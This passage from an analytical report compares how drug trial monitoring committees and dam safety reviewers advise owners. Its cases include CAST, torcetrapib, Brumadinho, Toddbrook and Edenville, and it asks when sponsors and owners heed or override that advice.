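Those managers have to judge advice about data they have not seen. They need the data to argue with the advice, but asking for it can damage the trial. The FDA warns that if the company later changes which patients it recruits or how it measures success, nobody can measure how far inside knowledge influenced the change, so the result may be hard to interpret. Arguing to keep a trial going could therefore spoil its evidence. The company has full formal authority, but the committee has most of the real authority because it has the information.

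The committee's advice can also reach people who do have a veto. Investigators and sponsors must tell ethics boards about significant new information, which can include the committee's recommendations, and a board may act on them at the hospitals it oversees. If the committee reports an excess of serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate whether the drug is responsible. If the sponsor finds a reasonable possibility that it is, the sponsor must tell the FDA and every investigator in the trial. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which orders a company to stop testing an unapproved drug.

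The record also remains after the trial ends, and lawyers for injured patients would presumably want it as much as the FDA would. A company that had continued the trial while more people died would find it very hard to explain to a jury why it had not followed a written recommendation to stop.

Sponsors are under much less pressure to follow a committee's advice to stop when the advice has nothing to do with harm. If the committee recommends stopping because the drug is very unlikely to show any benefit, a sponsor that continues wastes its money and its patients' time, but is unlikely to be sued for it. If the committee recommends stopping because the drug is working well, the FDA asks sponsors to consider whether they know enough about side effects, how long the benefit lasts and how different groups of patients respond. A sponsor that continues the trial to learn more about these may be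 doing what the regulator would prefer.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, paid for a large trial to find out whether they did.

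According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began recruiting in June 1987 for a trial of 4,400 patients that would compare three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with placebo. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only patients whose extra heartbeats subsided went on to random allocation, so a drug had seemed to work for everyone in the comparison.

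The planners chose a statistical test that looked only for benefit. According to *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, a book of case studies, they did so because proving that the drugs did harm was not the trial's main purpose, and a monitoring board was unlikely to let a trial run until the evidence of harm was strong enough to prove it. The board was due to meet twice a year.

The board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989 and, according to the journal editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, was surprised by the results. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported a combined 33 arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac events among patients taking encainide or flecainide, and nine among those taking placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute did so that month, 14 months before recruitment was due to finish. This report classes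 the decision as a termination.

In the final figures, summarised by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 10,000 trials.

The advice mattered beyond the trial because doctors were already prescribing flecainide, which the FDA had approved in 1985, and encainide, approved in 1986. The agency continued to recommend both for life-threatening arrhythmias. Jeremy Ruskin, a member of the monitoring board, warned in a journal editorial quoted by Pink Sheet that withdrawing the drugs could endanger patients with sustained arrhythmias who were doing well on them.

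The board let moricizine continue. Only 272 patients had entered that comparison, against 1,455 in the comparison of the other two drugs, and this was too little data to show the danger that emerged later. One of the investigators said at the time that there was no concern about the drug. The trial went on with about 1,300 patients until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it early as well. A later article, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that they stopped because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

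CAST is strong evidence that a committee can detect harm that treating doctors cannot see. It is weaker evidence about whether sponsors follow a committee's advice, because its sponsor, NHLBI, had no drug to sell.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, which raises HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, would follow its best-selling drug, Lipitor. In the ILLUMINATE trial, about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, Lipitor's active ingredient, with or without torcetrapib.

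On 2 December 2006 the trial's monitoring board told Pfizer that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and advised the company to stop the trial. Pfizer announced the same day that it was ending the trial, and it stopped developing the drug.

These numbers were much less stark than those in CAST. There were about four extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly 0.7% of trials. An equally strong result in the drug's favor would have just missed the halfway boundary in the earlier example, which requires about 0.5%. A manager who wanted to continue could also have pointed to some impressive laboratory results. The full trial report in 2007 showed that torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and cut LDL, the harmful kind, by 25%. But patients taking it had 25% more major cardiovascular events, and in the final count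 93 of them had died, against 59 in the comparison group.

Pfizer gave up a drug it had spent many hundreds of millions of dollars on, following the advice of a committee that it had no legal duty to obey. It may have done so because of the consequences of refusing, or because its managers didn't want to give people a drug that seemed to be killing them, and outsiders can't tell which.

### When sponsors and committees part ways

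A committee can recommend that a trial continue, but it can't make the sponsor pay for it. In the CONVINCE trial, 16,602 people with high blood pressure took either a form of verapamil or one of two older drugs. The sponsor closed the trial two years early for business reasons. By then 364 patients in one group and 365 in the other had died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack or stroke. Those were too few cases to show whether the drugs were equally good, so the participants had accepted the trial's risks without the question being settled. The closure doesn't count as a halt, since no review caused it.

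A sponsor may also stop a trial when its committee has not agreed to. The Women's Health Initiative, an NIH programme, included a trial of oestrogen for women who had had a hysterectomy. The trial's monitoring board could not agree on whether to stop, and some members preferred to continue and write to the participants about the risks. NIH ended the treatment in February 2004, about a year early.

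In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring board told the company and US health officials that it was concerned about outdated data in the announcement, and the government published that concern within a day. AstraZeneca then revised the figure to 76%. NIH had convened the board, which was overseeing several vaccine trials. A committee picked by the company would probably have found it harder to get the government to speak up so quickly.

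In other cases the advice is hard to determine. Gallo describes a cancer trial that measured how long patients lived before their disease got worse. The official measure used specialists at a central office to judge the scans, but the patients' own doctors judged them too. The plan was to count 287 deaths or cases of worsening disease, with an interim check at about 60% of that number.

The local doctors' assessments showed a 31% lower rate of worsening or death in patients on the drug, enough to cross the boundary for success. The central assessments showed a rate only 10% lower, which met the threshold for stopping the trial for futility.

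The trial team had suspected that the central reading might be biased. Once a patient's own doctor decides that the cancer has grown, the patient usually has no more scans. If the central specialists disagree, they have no later scans to review, so the patient drops out of their count just when the disease may be getting worse.

The committee chose to tell a few designated managers and the chair of the steering committee that the trial had crossed both thresholds. The sponsor set up a new panel to review the disputed cases without knowing who was taking the drug. By the panel's reading, the reduction was 26%, slightly too small to have stopped the trial for success. The sponsor then made that reading the official measure and set an earlier end date, partly because cases were accumulating slowly. The final results were slightly less favourable than the interim ones on all three readings.

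In Gallo's account, the committee reported the interim results but did not recommend stopping the trial, so nobody overrode it. Once the managers knew these results, however, they could rescue a trial that was about to fail on its original measure. Gallo points out that the change of measure favoured the drug, and that the people who approved it knew how weak the original measure looked. The new measure may well have been more accurate, but the company chose it after learning that it suited the drug better. Gallo wonders whether the committee could have warned only that the two readings disagreed, though he isn't sure that this would have been enough to make the sponsor act.

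### How often sponsors reject advice

These cases don't show how often sponsors reject a committee's advice. Companies have little reason to publicise a refusal, and the rejection rate would depend heavily on which recommendations were counted. If committees made 95 recommendations to continue and five to stop, and sponsors rejected two of the five, the rate would be 2% of all recommendations but 40% of the recommendations to stop, which are the ones a sponsor might want to reject.

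Committee members who expect a sponsor to refuse their advice may also hold back, for example by asking for a new consent form when they would have preferred to stop the trial. The records would then show that the sponsor accepted the committee's advice. The FDA is probably best placed to find out more, since it asks sponsors to report every recommendation about safety and can obtain the minutes afterwards. A useful study would compare those minutes with what each sponsor did next, separately for recommendations based on harm, futility and benefit.

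### Stopping too soon

Committees can also be wrong to recommend stopping. Pfizer tested Sutent, a cancer drug already on sale for other tumours, in patients with a rare pancreatic cancer. It planned to recruit 340 patients but ended the trial after 171 on its committee's advice. In the placebo group 21 patients had died, compared with nine on Sutent, and the disease took about twice as long to progress in those on the drug (11.4 months against 5.5).

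The committee understandably didn't want to leave people on placebo. But it acted before the first formal check for benefit in the trial's plan, so no statistical boundary had limited the risk of mistaking chance for a benefit. One of the FDA's outside advisers criticised the decision to stop early when the agency considered the drug for this cancer in 2011. The FDA approved the drug for this use that year, but the approval doesn't settle how large the benefit was.

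Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, even when they follow the rules. In the trial with a check after 100 deaths, if the drug really cuts deaths by 28%, then on average 42 of every 100 deaths occur in the drug group and 58 in the placebo group. The boundary allows the committee to stop the trial only if 36 or fewer of the 100 deaths are in the drug group, and at 36 to 64 the drug appears to cut deaths by 44%. Around one trial in eight would be lucky enough to stop halfway, and all of those would overstate the drug's effect.

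This matters to patients because doctors use the size of the benefit to decide whether side effects are acceptable. A short trial also gives rare side effects less time to appear. In 2006 the FDA advised committees to recommend stopping early for benefit only when the data are "truly compelling", and warned that results may be difficult to interpret if a trial stops before reaching its stopping boundary.

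Stopping too soon for harm is a harder mistake to detect. Committees look at many kinds of side effect, and some will be more common in the drug group by chance. If a harmless drug is tested against placebo for 20 unrelated side effects, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will falsely appear more or less common with the drug. A committee that recommended stopping whenever a side effect looked more common would end trials of good drugs, and with the trials over, probably nobody would ever find out that the drugs were good.

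The FDA's main answer is to have committees weigh safety data alongside signs of benefit, and to recommend smaller changes when those are enough. A committee can ask the sponsor to lower the dose or exclude the patients who seem most at risk. It can also ask investigators to tell participants about the new risk and let them decide again whether to stay in the trial.

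## Auburn and Brumadinho: expert panels at dams

Dam owners use expert panels much as drug companies use monitoring committees. The owner asks a few outside specialists to check its work, then decides how to respond to their advice. Trial patients have agreed to take part and can leave, but people living below a dam may never have heard of the panel that reviews it.

### What a panel does

A panel usually has three to five members, who between them know about soil, rock, floods and concrete. They read the owner's investigations and calculations, visit the site, question the engineers and write a report. During construction they return at important stages, for example to inspect the bare foundation before workers cover it. Once the dam is in use, they review monitoring data, such as the water pressure inside the dam and the movement of its surface.

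In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses most nonfederal hydroelectric dams, often requires an owner to appoint a "board of consultants" of at least three independent engineers before it builds or substantially repairs a dam. The owner proposes and pays the engineers, but FERC must approve them. The owner must send FERC the board's reports, along with a plan for following each recommendation or its reasons for rejecting it. The board can only advise, but FERC can refuse to let construction begin, so it may order the owner to follow advice that the owner rejected. British law goes further and makes some of an inspecting engineer's recommendations binding on a reservoir's owner.

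Mining companies build dams to hold tailings, the wet, finely ground rock left over from processing ore. In August 2020 the UN Environment Programme, an association of large mining companies and a network of investors published a global standard for these dams. It requires a company to appoint an independent tailings review board for any dam whose failure would have very high or extreme consequences. Board members certify in writing that they follow best practice in avoiding conflicts of interest, and they report to a senior executive who answers to the chief executive. Under the standard, purchasing staff may advise on the choice of the dam's lead engineer but may not make the decision. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, though members of the mining association have committed to it. The company still picks the reviewers and decides whether to follow their advice.

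### Auburn: how far could the ground move?

FERC does not license dams that the federal government builds. Auburn Dam, on the American River above Sacramento, California, was a project of the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that builds irrigation dams in the western states. Congress authorised it in 1965 as a huge earth dam, according to *Auburn Dam* (Rogers, 2009), a history that the bureau published. The bureau's chief designer then changed it to a thin concrete arch about 700 feet high, with the longest span in the world for a dam of that type.

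On 1 August 1975, after contractors had begun work on the foundation of Auburn Dam, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck near Oroville, about 45 miles to the north. It broke the ground in places where geologists had not expected movement. A failure at Auburn would have sent a 100-foot wave down the valley and destroyed Folsom Dam on the way to Sacramento. The White House later counted 750,000 people living downstream.

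In April 1976 a committee of the Association of Engineering Geologists reported that a similar earthquake near Auburn would cause the proposed dam to fail, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's 2013 fact sheet *Auburn Dam*. Two months later the bureau's new Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed and killed 11 people. Thomas Aiken, who worked on the Auburn project, recalled that the bureau's staff began to second-guess themselves and lost the public's confidence.

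The bureau hired Woodward-Clyde, a San Francisco consulting firm, to study the faults. In 1977 the Interior Department told the bureau to prove, by its own guidelines, that the faults at the site were inactive before anyone decided on the dam's design. That summer Woodward-Clyde reported six active faults within 20 miles and put the probability of an active fault under the dam at "very low to low". But it also estimated that a magnitude 6.5 earthquake could shift the foundation by nine inches, a lot for a thin arch.

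According to Aiken, the bureau's head geologist looked for other geologists who would refute the firm's findings. The US Geological Survey (USGS), a scientific agency in the same department, was reviewing the report, and the bureau probably hoped for its support too. The USGS instead warned of a shift of more than three feet.

| Who | Largest shift in the foundation |
|---|---|
| Woodward-Clyde, 1977 | 9 inches |
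| USGS, 1978 | More than 3 feet |
| State of California, 1978–79 | At least 5 inches in Rogers' account, 9 inches in the USGS's |
| Interior Secretary's decision, 1979 | 9 inches |
| USGS in 1996, using newer data | 24 to 36 inches |

USGS's *Review of seismic-hazard issues associated with the Auburn Dam project* (1996) explains why the estimates differed so much. The site had no soil layers that could show how far the faults under the dam had moved in past earthquakes, so Woodward-Clyde relied on trenches across other faults in the region, where a soil layer about 100,000 years old had moved 2.4 feet. The firm judged that at least three earthquakes had caused this movement, which gives 0.8 feet (9.6 inches) for each. Two earthquakes would give 14.4 inches each. These figures are also averages, so one of the three shifts could have been considerably larger than 9.6 inches.

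Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus approved the nine-inch figure in July 1979. The USGS later described it as a consensus of the geological teams, although its own 1978 estimate had been four times as high. Rogers says the bureau quickly sided with its consultants, and California congressman Leo Ryan accused it of skipping the careful analysis that the USGS findings required. Andrus's decision was a partial override, because he accepted that the ground might move but rejected the most pessimistic estimate of how far. In 1996 the USGS recommended reviewing the figure, while stressing that its own larger estimates should not necessarily be used for design.

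### Why nobody finished Auburn Dam

The outside reviews ended the thin arch design. The bureau's fact sheet says that the possible movement of the foundation led it to reconsider that design, and in 1980 it recommended a much heavier curved gravity dam, which would hold back the water by its own weight. The reviews also delayed the project, since the bureau couldn't choose a design until the earthquake question was settled. The delay counts as a halt, though an incomplete one, because Congress kept paying for work on the foundation until 1979, over the objections of Senator Alan Cranston, who called the spending irresponsible.

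The reviews did not establish that Auburn was an unsafe place for a dam. In December 1980 the Carter administration announced that the bureau could build a safe dam there, and offered its support if the problems of cost and water rights could be solved. Neither problem was solved. The estimated cost had reached $3 billion, and the Reagan administration wanted local beneficiaries to pay more of it. A flood in 1986 revived interest in the dam, but it also drew attention to levees and to a smaller dam that would hold water only during floods, both of which were cheaper. A bill for the smaller dam failed in the House in 1992. By 2007 the bureau estimated that the full project would cost $6 billion to $10 billion.

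The only outright refusal came in December 2008, when California's State Water Resources Control Board revoked the bureau's right to the water because the bureau had not used it. The board had a binding veto, but its reason was unrelated to earthquakes. Congress has not withdrawn its 1965 authorisation of the dam, and the bureau still listed it as an active project in 2013.

Rogers thinks the government would probably have finished the dam if the Oroville earthquake and the Teton collapse hadn't happened. That seems plausible, because political support was solid until 1975 and an environmental lawsuit had failed to stop the work. But in 1977 President Carter put Auburn on a list of water projects to cancel, partly because it would have subsidised farmers by $1,626 an acre, so it would have faced trouble over money anyway. The most reasonable reading is that the earthquake advice delayed the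 project by five years, and that by then the federal government was much less willing to pay for large dams. The advice probably also raised the price, since a heavier dam needs more concrete.

### The factor of safety

The experts at Auburn argued about how far the ground might move, while the argument at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, was over the factor of safety. The factor of safety is the strength available to hold a slope in place divided by the load pushing it down. At 1.0 the two are equal and the slope is about to fail.

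A slope with a factor of safety of 1.3 can lose 23% of its strength before it fails, while one with a factor of 1.09 can lose only 8%. Engineers want a margin because they estimate strength from a limited number of tests. If, for illustration, their estimates are typically off by about 10% in either direction, a dam with a calculated factor of 1.09 has roughly a 20% chance of an actual factor below 1.0, compared with about 1% for a dam calculated at 1.3. A dam that is still standing has had a factor above 1.0 so far, but rain or slow movement can still lower it below 1.0.

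Tailings dams have more than one factor of safety because the strength of wet tailings depends on how fast they deform. If they deform slowly, water seeps out and the grains keep their grip. If they deform quickly, the trapped water carries some of the load and the grains can lose their grip. Loose tailings may then flow like a liquid within seconds, which engineers call liquefaction. Brazil's engineering standard at the time set a minimum of 1.5 for the slow case but left the minimum for the fast case to the engineer's judgement.

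### Brumadinho: a panel and a certificate

The mining company Vale stopped adding tailings to Dam I, at its Córrego do Feijão mine, in 2016. The dam was 86 metres high, and Vale's offices and canteen stood below it. Two kinds of outside reviewer were supposed to guard against a failure. Vale had set up a panel of international experts, which could only advise. Brazilian rules also required Vale to send the national mining agency a declaration that the dam was stable, signed by an engineer, twice a year. The agency could shut the dam down if Vale didn't send one, so an auditor who refused to sign had something close to a veto, although Vale chose and paid the auditor.

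In late 2017 the panel recommended a minimum factor of safety of 1.3 for the fast case. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, calculated 1.09 for the same case, well below the panel's minimum. TÜV SÜD's engineers used a minimum of 1.05 instead and signed a declaration. They signed another that September, four months before the collapse, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports victims' families.

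Brazilian prosecutors say that the consultancy Potamos calculated a safety factor almost as low in 2017 and insisted on 1.3, and that another firm, Tractebel, declined to certify the dam in September 2018. Vale turned to TÜV SÜD both times. Vale needed only one auditor to approve the dam, much like a device company that can send its study to one ethics board after another.

The engineers may have signed partly because of commercial pressure. In May 2018 one of them wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly speaking, they couldn't sign. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. TÜV SÜD risked losing other contracts with Vale. The engineers also had a technical argument, since they took the figure of 1.05 from published research and the national standard specified no number. TÜV SÜD believed that its Brazilian division and Vale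 had followed local laws and standards, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, a campaign group's summary of the case, describes the calculation method as new and faulty.

The Brumadinho dam collapsed at lunchtime on 25 January 2019. The tailings liquefied and buried the canteen, and 270 people died. The families' association counts 272 victims because two of the women were pregnant, as Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026) explains. Engineers commissioned by Vale's lawyers concluded that slow deformation and heavy rain had set off the collapse, and that the dam had shown no obvious signs of distress beforehand. A reviewer relying on the monitoring alone could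 easily have thought the dam was safe, so the calculated factor of safety was probably the clearest warning anyone had.

### The cases in court

In 2021 Vale agreed to pay the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities about $7 billion in reparations. The following year the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) charged Vale with misleading investors, alleging that the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). It settled for $55.9 million in March 2023, so the case never went to trial.

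Brazil's criminal case has moved slowly, partly because the courts argued until December 2022 about whether it belonged in the state or federal system. TRF6 (2026), the federal appeals court for Minas Gerais, announced that hearings would begin on 23 February 2026 with 17 defendants, including Vale and TÜV SÜD, on charges of homicide and environmental crimes. ECCHR (2026) says the court sits every Monday and Friday, with hearings scheduled until May 2027.

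It is still disputed whether Vale's top management was responsible for the collapse. In March 2024 TRF6 dismissed the case against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time, because it found no evidence that he was involved. The Superior Court of Justice, a higher court, reversed the dismissal by a majority. Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026) reported the ruling in April, while Estado de Minas reported the judgment as finished on 2 June. The court also rejected requests from Vale and TÜV SÜD engineers to end the prosecutions, according to Correio da Manhã (2026).

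A Munich court is deciding whether TÜV SÜD owes damages to victims and municipalities. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court planned to call technical experts and witnesses, according to the claimants' lawyers (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). The engineers who certified the dam are due to testify in Munich (Nascimento, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, 2026). Munich prosecutors are running a separate criminal investigation, which in May they expected to finish by early 2027.

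### Who read the advice

Auburn's owner, the Bureau of Reclamation, also hired its own consultants and did not like what they found. But it could not replace the State of California or the USGS, which did not depend on the bureau for work. Members of Congress and newspapers discussed the findings while the decision was still open. The Interior Secretary, who oversaw both the bureau and the USGS, had to choose between their estimates in public. He did not take the most cautious advice, but he could not ignore the problem.

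At Brumadinho, the panel's recommendation and the auditors' doubts went to Vale, while the mining agency got a signed declaration that the dam was stable. In November 2019 the agency concluded that Vale had also withheld warning signs, including problems that arose while workers were installing drains in 2018. It said it could have taken emergency measures if it had known. Regulators have an interest in making such claims after a disaster, and the agency was thinly staffed and might have missed the signs anyway. Still, the people with the power to close the dam never saw the two numbers.

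The certificate system could protect people when an auditor refused to certify a dam. Two weeks after the collapse, the consultancy Walm declined to certify another Vale dam, at Barão de Cocais, and the agency ordered several hundred people below it to leave their homes. By early April 2019 the agency had shut down more than 50 dams that lacked a valid declaration. Later that year it set a legal minimum safety factor of 1.3 for the fast case. The rules on certificates were largely the same as before the collapse, but auditors had just seen colleagues arrested. Some may have refused to certify sound dams out of fear, and that fear may fade.

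The 2020 standard partly addresses this problem, because a review board's warning should now reach an executive who is senior enough to act on it and could not easily deny knowing about it later. But that executive works for the company that would have to pay for the repairs, and a tailings review board's reports, unlike those of a FERC board of consultants, need not go to a regulator.

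## Toddbrook and Edenville: binding safety powers at two dams

At Brumadinho, the people who could close the dam never saw the warning. At both Toddbrook in England and Edenville in Michigan, someone with binding powers found a serious defect and ordered the owner to deal with it, but part of Toddbrook's spillway collapsed in August 2019 and Edenville Dam failed completely in May 2020.

### Who does what under the Reservoirs Act

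Dale Dyke Dam near Sheffield collapsed in 1864, killing 244 people. Parliament passed no reservoir safety law until 1930, after two more dams had failed. The Reservoirs Act 1975 replaced that law and still governs reservoirs in England. *Toddbrook Reservoir Independent Review Report* (Balmforth, 2020) explains how the system works. David Balmforth, a former president of the Institution of Civil Engineers, wrote it after the environment secretary asked him to investigate the collapse at Toddbrook.

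The Act applies to reservoirs that can hold more than 25,000 cubic metres, or about ten Olympic swimming pools. England has 2,082 such reservoirs. The owner is responsible for safety, but three other parties oversee each reservoir.

A supervising engineer, who is often the owner's employee, visits at least once a year and sends the owner an annual statement, with a copy to the regulator. Supervising engineers who think a reservoir may be unsafe can call for a full inspection at any time or go straight to the regulator.

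An inspecting engineer, who must be independent of the owner, examines the reservoir at least every ten years. The engineer can require "measures in the interests of safety", each with a deadline, and the owner must carry them out. Only engineers whom the government has appointed to special panels may serve as inspecting engineers, and the Institution of Civil Engineers reassesses them every five years.

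The Environment Agency, the regulator, records the measures and deadlines and follows up with owners who are late. If an owner still doesn't act, the agency can do the work and charge the owner, which it had done twice in the year before Balmforth's review. It did not judge whether the measures were the right ones. It had 13 reservoir staff, many of them part-time.

The inspecting engineer has most of the power. The Act lets an owner challenge a measure, but the agency would not normally expect an owner to do so. The weak point is that a reservoir stays full unless an engineer orders the owner to lower it, whereas a study can't start until an ethics board approves it.

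### Toddbrook's inspection and its deadline

Toddbrook's earth dam, 24 metres high, has stood above the Derbyshire town of Whaley Bridge since 1840. A flood in 1964 damaged its only spillway, the channel that carries excess water past a dam. The inspecting engineer then made a binding safety requirement for much more capacity. To meet it, the owner built a second spillway in 1969–70, and this concrete chute down the face of the dam is the structure that later collapsed.

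In November 2018 an engineer from the consultancy Mott MacDonald inspected Toddbrook reservoir for its owner, the Canal & River Trust. The dam seemed to be in good condition. He didn't closely examine the steep middle section of the spillway chute because nobody could work there safely without ropes. Such omissions were not unusual.

He changed his mind when he later read the construction drawings, which showed no drains under the chute and no barrier linking its top to the dam's watertight clay core. In his report, which the trust received in draft on 4 April 2019 and in final form on 30 April, he called the risk of water damage to the spillway "significant" and "credible".

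He required the trust to review the spillway within 18 months, by October 2020, and show that fast-flowing water would not damage it. The trust also had to make any necessary improvements, by a deadline that the engineer overseeing the review would set later. Separately, as maintenance, he told the trust to clear the plants from the chute and reseal its joints, so that water could not get under the slabs and push them up.

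The trust downgraded the reservoir from "fair" to "poor" on its own scale, but did not consider it an emergency. On 2 July the supervising engineer emailed his manager about the required work, and the request went to a monthly approvals board. When the Met Office issued a weather warning on 30 July, the trust took no action at the reservoir. It was relying on the spillway having been designed for the largest plausible flood, an assumption its inspecting engineer had questioned three months earlier.

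Water poured down the chute at high speed for about 12 hours. When fast water hits a raised edge, such as the lip of a crack, its speed turns into pressure, which can force water into the crack. Balmforth's panel estimated that between 240,000 and 1.8 million litres could have entered this way. The water turned the earth beneath the slabs into slurry, which lifted the lower slabs and escaped, leaving a large hole.

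On the morning of 1 August, as the flow dropped, the first slab fell into the hole. The emergency services moved 1,500 people out of Whaley Bridge. About 800 tonnes of the dam had washed away, and the clay core was almost exposed. The dam held, though Balmforth thought it might have breached if nobody had lowered the water.

### Would a shorter deadline have helped?

Balmforth criticised the order for not conveying urgency. The trust's managers told his panel that they could have acted at once if the supervising engineer had called the work urgent, and that the investigation would have taken a few months. But the spillway failed three months after the final report. Even if the engineer had set a deadline of six months instead of 18, it would have fallen at the end of October 2019, three months after the failure.

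Two other steps had a better chance. One was to lower the water during the investigation, as earlier owners had done for years at a time. Later modelling suggested that lowering it by about five metres would probably have prevented the damage. The engineer didn't require this, and Balmforth says that engineers are reluctant to order it unless the threat seems imminent. The flood that broke the spillway had about a 1% chance of occurring in any year, or roughly 1.5% over the 18 months. That looks rather high for a dam just above a town, though an engineer could reasonably call it remote.

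The other step was to seal the joints, which was the quickest and cheapest protection. The engineer said he had asked for this on the day of the inspection, and Balmforth thought it might have saved the spillway. Eight months later the trust had done little more than clear the plants. The trust had a legal duty to do this maintenance, but the agency could not serve a notice to enforce it, or do the work itself and charge the trust, as it could with safety measures.

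### Fifty years of inspections

Four inspecting engineers examined Toddbrook between the building of its second spillway and 2018. None identified the risk that the spillway would break up, and apparently none looked at the drawings. Balmforth found that inspecting engineers tended to work forward from their predecessor's report, partly because old records were hard to get. The 2010 inspector understandably thought the spillway looked in good condition, because its joints had been cleaned and resealed two years earlier.

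The faults were mostly invisible from the surface. The slabs were only 150 millimetres thick and had hardly any steel in them. The joints running down the slope were not sealed against water, and the drawings did not show them. American engineers had researched how water is forced through cracks in spillways, but British engineers seem to have known less about it.

In 2018, unlike in 2010, the supervising engineer put together a package of records, including the drawings, before the inspection. The 2010 inspector saw the drawings only when he checked his successor's report, and they worried him too. In 2010 he probably needed better information more than he needed another reviewer.

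The supervising engineer had much less influence over his employer. He looked after about 25 reservoirs. In four reports between 2015 and 2018 he noted plants growing on the spillway, and he had asked for maintenance many times with little result. He could have gone to the agency, but he didn't think it was his job to challenge the trust's response. He held a fairly junior post in the team that would have carried out his recommendations. Balmforth recommended that supervising engineers report directly to the director responsible for safety.

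### Compliance and safety

The trust had complied with the law for as long as it had owned the reservoir, and the agency had never needed to issue an enforcement notice. The agency reported 97% compliance across England and took this as evidence that reservoirs were safe. Yet both the agency and the trust told Balmforth that compliance is not the same as safety. On 31 July 2019 Toddbrook met its legal requirements because its deadline was still 15 months away.

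No one had died in a UK dam failure since the 1930 act. That is a good record, but disasters are so rare that we can't tell from it how much the inspections contributed.

Balmforth's panel considered having someone check each inspection, but decided that dividing the responsibility would make inspections worse. It preferred to periodically check a sample. Sah and Stiglitz's working paper gives some support to the panel's concern, since the judges in it lower their standards when they know someone else will check.

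The agency suggested a bigger change, requiring the inspecting engineer to certify a reservoir as "safe to operate", as engineers already do after major building work. An engineer with doubts could then no longer leave a reservoir full just by setting a distant deadline. Balmforth wanted the government to explore the idea, including who would be liable if the certificate was wrong. Another difficulty, shown by Brazil's certificates, is that an owner may look for someone willing to sign.

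According to the government's page on the review, *Toddbrook reservoir incident (2019)* (2019), ministers accepted all 22 of Balmforth's recommendations in March 2020. One was to give the agency the power over maintenance that it lacked, which Balmforth thought might need new legislation. Others were to use clearer wording about urgency, provide guidance on when to lower the water, and have the engineers and the owner meet within a month of each inspection. The government also asked Balmforth to lead a second review covering reservoir law as a whole.

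### Edenville: fourteen years of extensions

Edenville Dam, built in the 1920s, held back Wixom Lake in central Michigan with about 6,000 feet of earth embankment. It needed a federal licence because it generated electricity, and FERC, the agency that licenses hydroelectric dams, issued one in 1998. FERC required the dam's spillways to handle the "probable maximum flood", the largest flood that the worst plausible combination of weather and ground conditions could cause, but they could handle about half of it.

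FERC raised the problem with the dam's owner in January 1999. Boyce Hydro, a private company, took over the licence in 2004 and promised to build an extra spillway that year, but never did. FERC held meetings, granted extensions and received incomplete plans. In June 2017 it issued a 52-page order to comply, and that November it ordered Boyce to stop generating electricity, but then suspended the second order for a few weeks. This history comes from the Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order on Liability* (2026), a ruling on claims by several thousand property owners after the dam failed.

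Boyce said it couldn't afford the work. Its manager, Lee Mueller, also argued that FERC was planning for a flood expected less than once in 500,000 years. That may be a fair estimate for the largest plausible flood, but the dam could also fail in smaller, more frequent ones.

After the failure, FERC hired a team of independent engineers to investigate. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*, report that the people involved thought half the maximum flood was very unlikely. A later analysis found that the spillways could only just pass a flood with one chance in 200 of occurring in any year, even with the gates open about nine feet, and the hoists could normally lift them only about seven feet. At that rate, there was about a 7% chance of a flood that would overtop the dam during the 14 years of negotiation, a danger hidden by stating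 the spillways' capacity as a share of the far larger maximum flood.

### Why revocation ended FERC's power

On 10 September 2018 FERC revoked the Edenville licence, saying that Boyce, the owner, had "knowingly and willfully refused" to comply for more than a decade. The revocation took effect 15 days later, and Boyce had to disable its generating equipment.

FERC's authority over Edenville came from the licence. Michigan's dam safety law covers most dams in the state but exempts those under a federal licence, so when the licence ended, responsibility for regulating the dam passed to the state environment department, now called EGLE. FERC still regulated the other three Boyce dams on the same river. It knew it was handing over Edenville, and argued that the state and the local community would have "increased authority" to deal with the owner.

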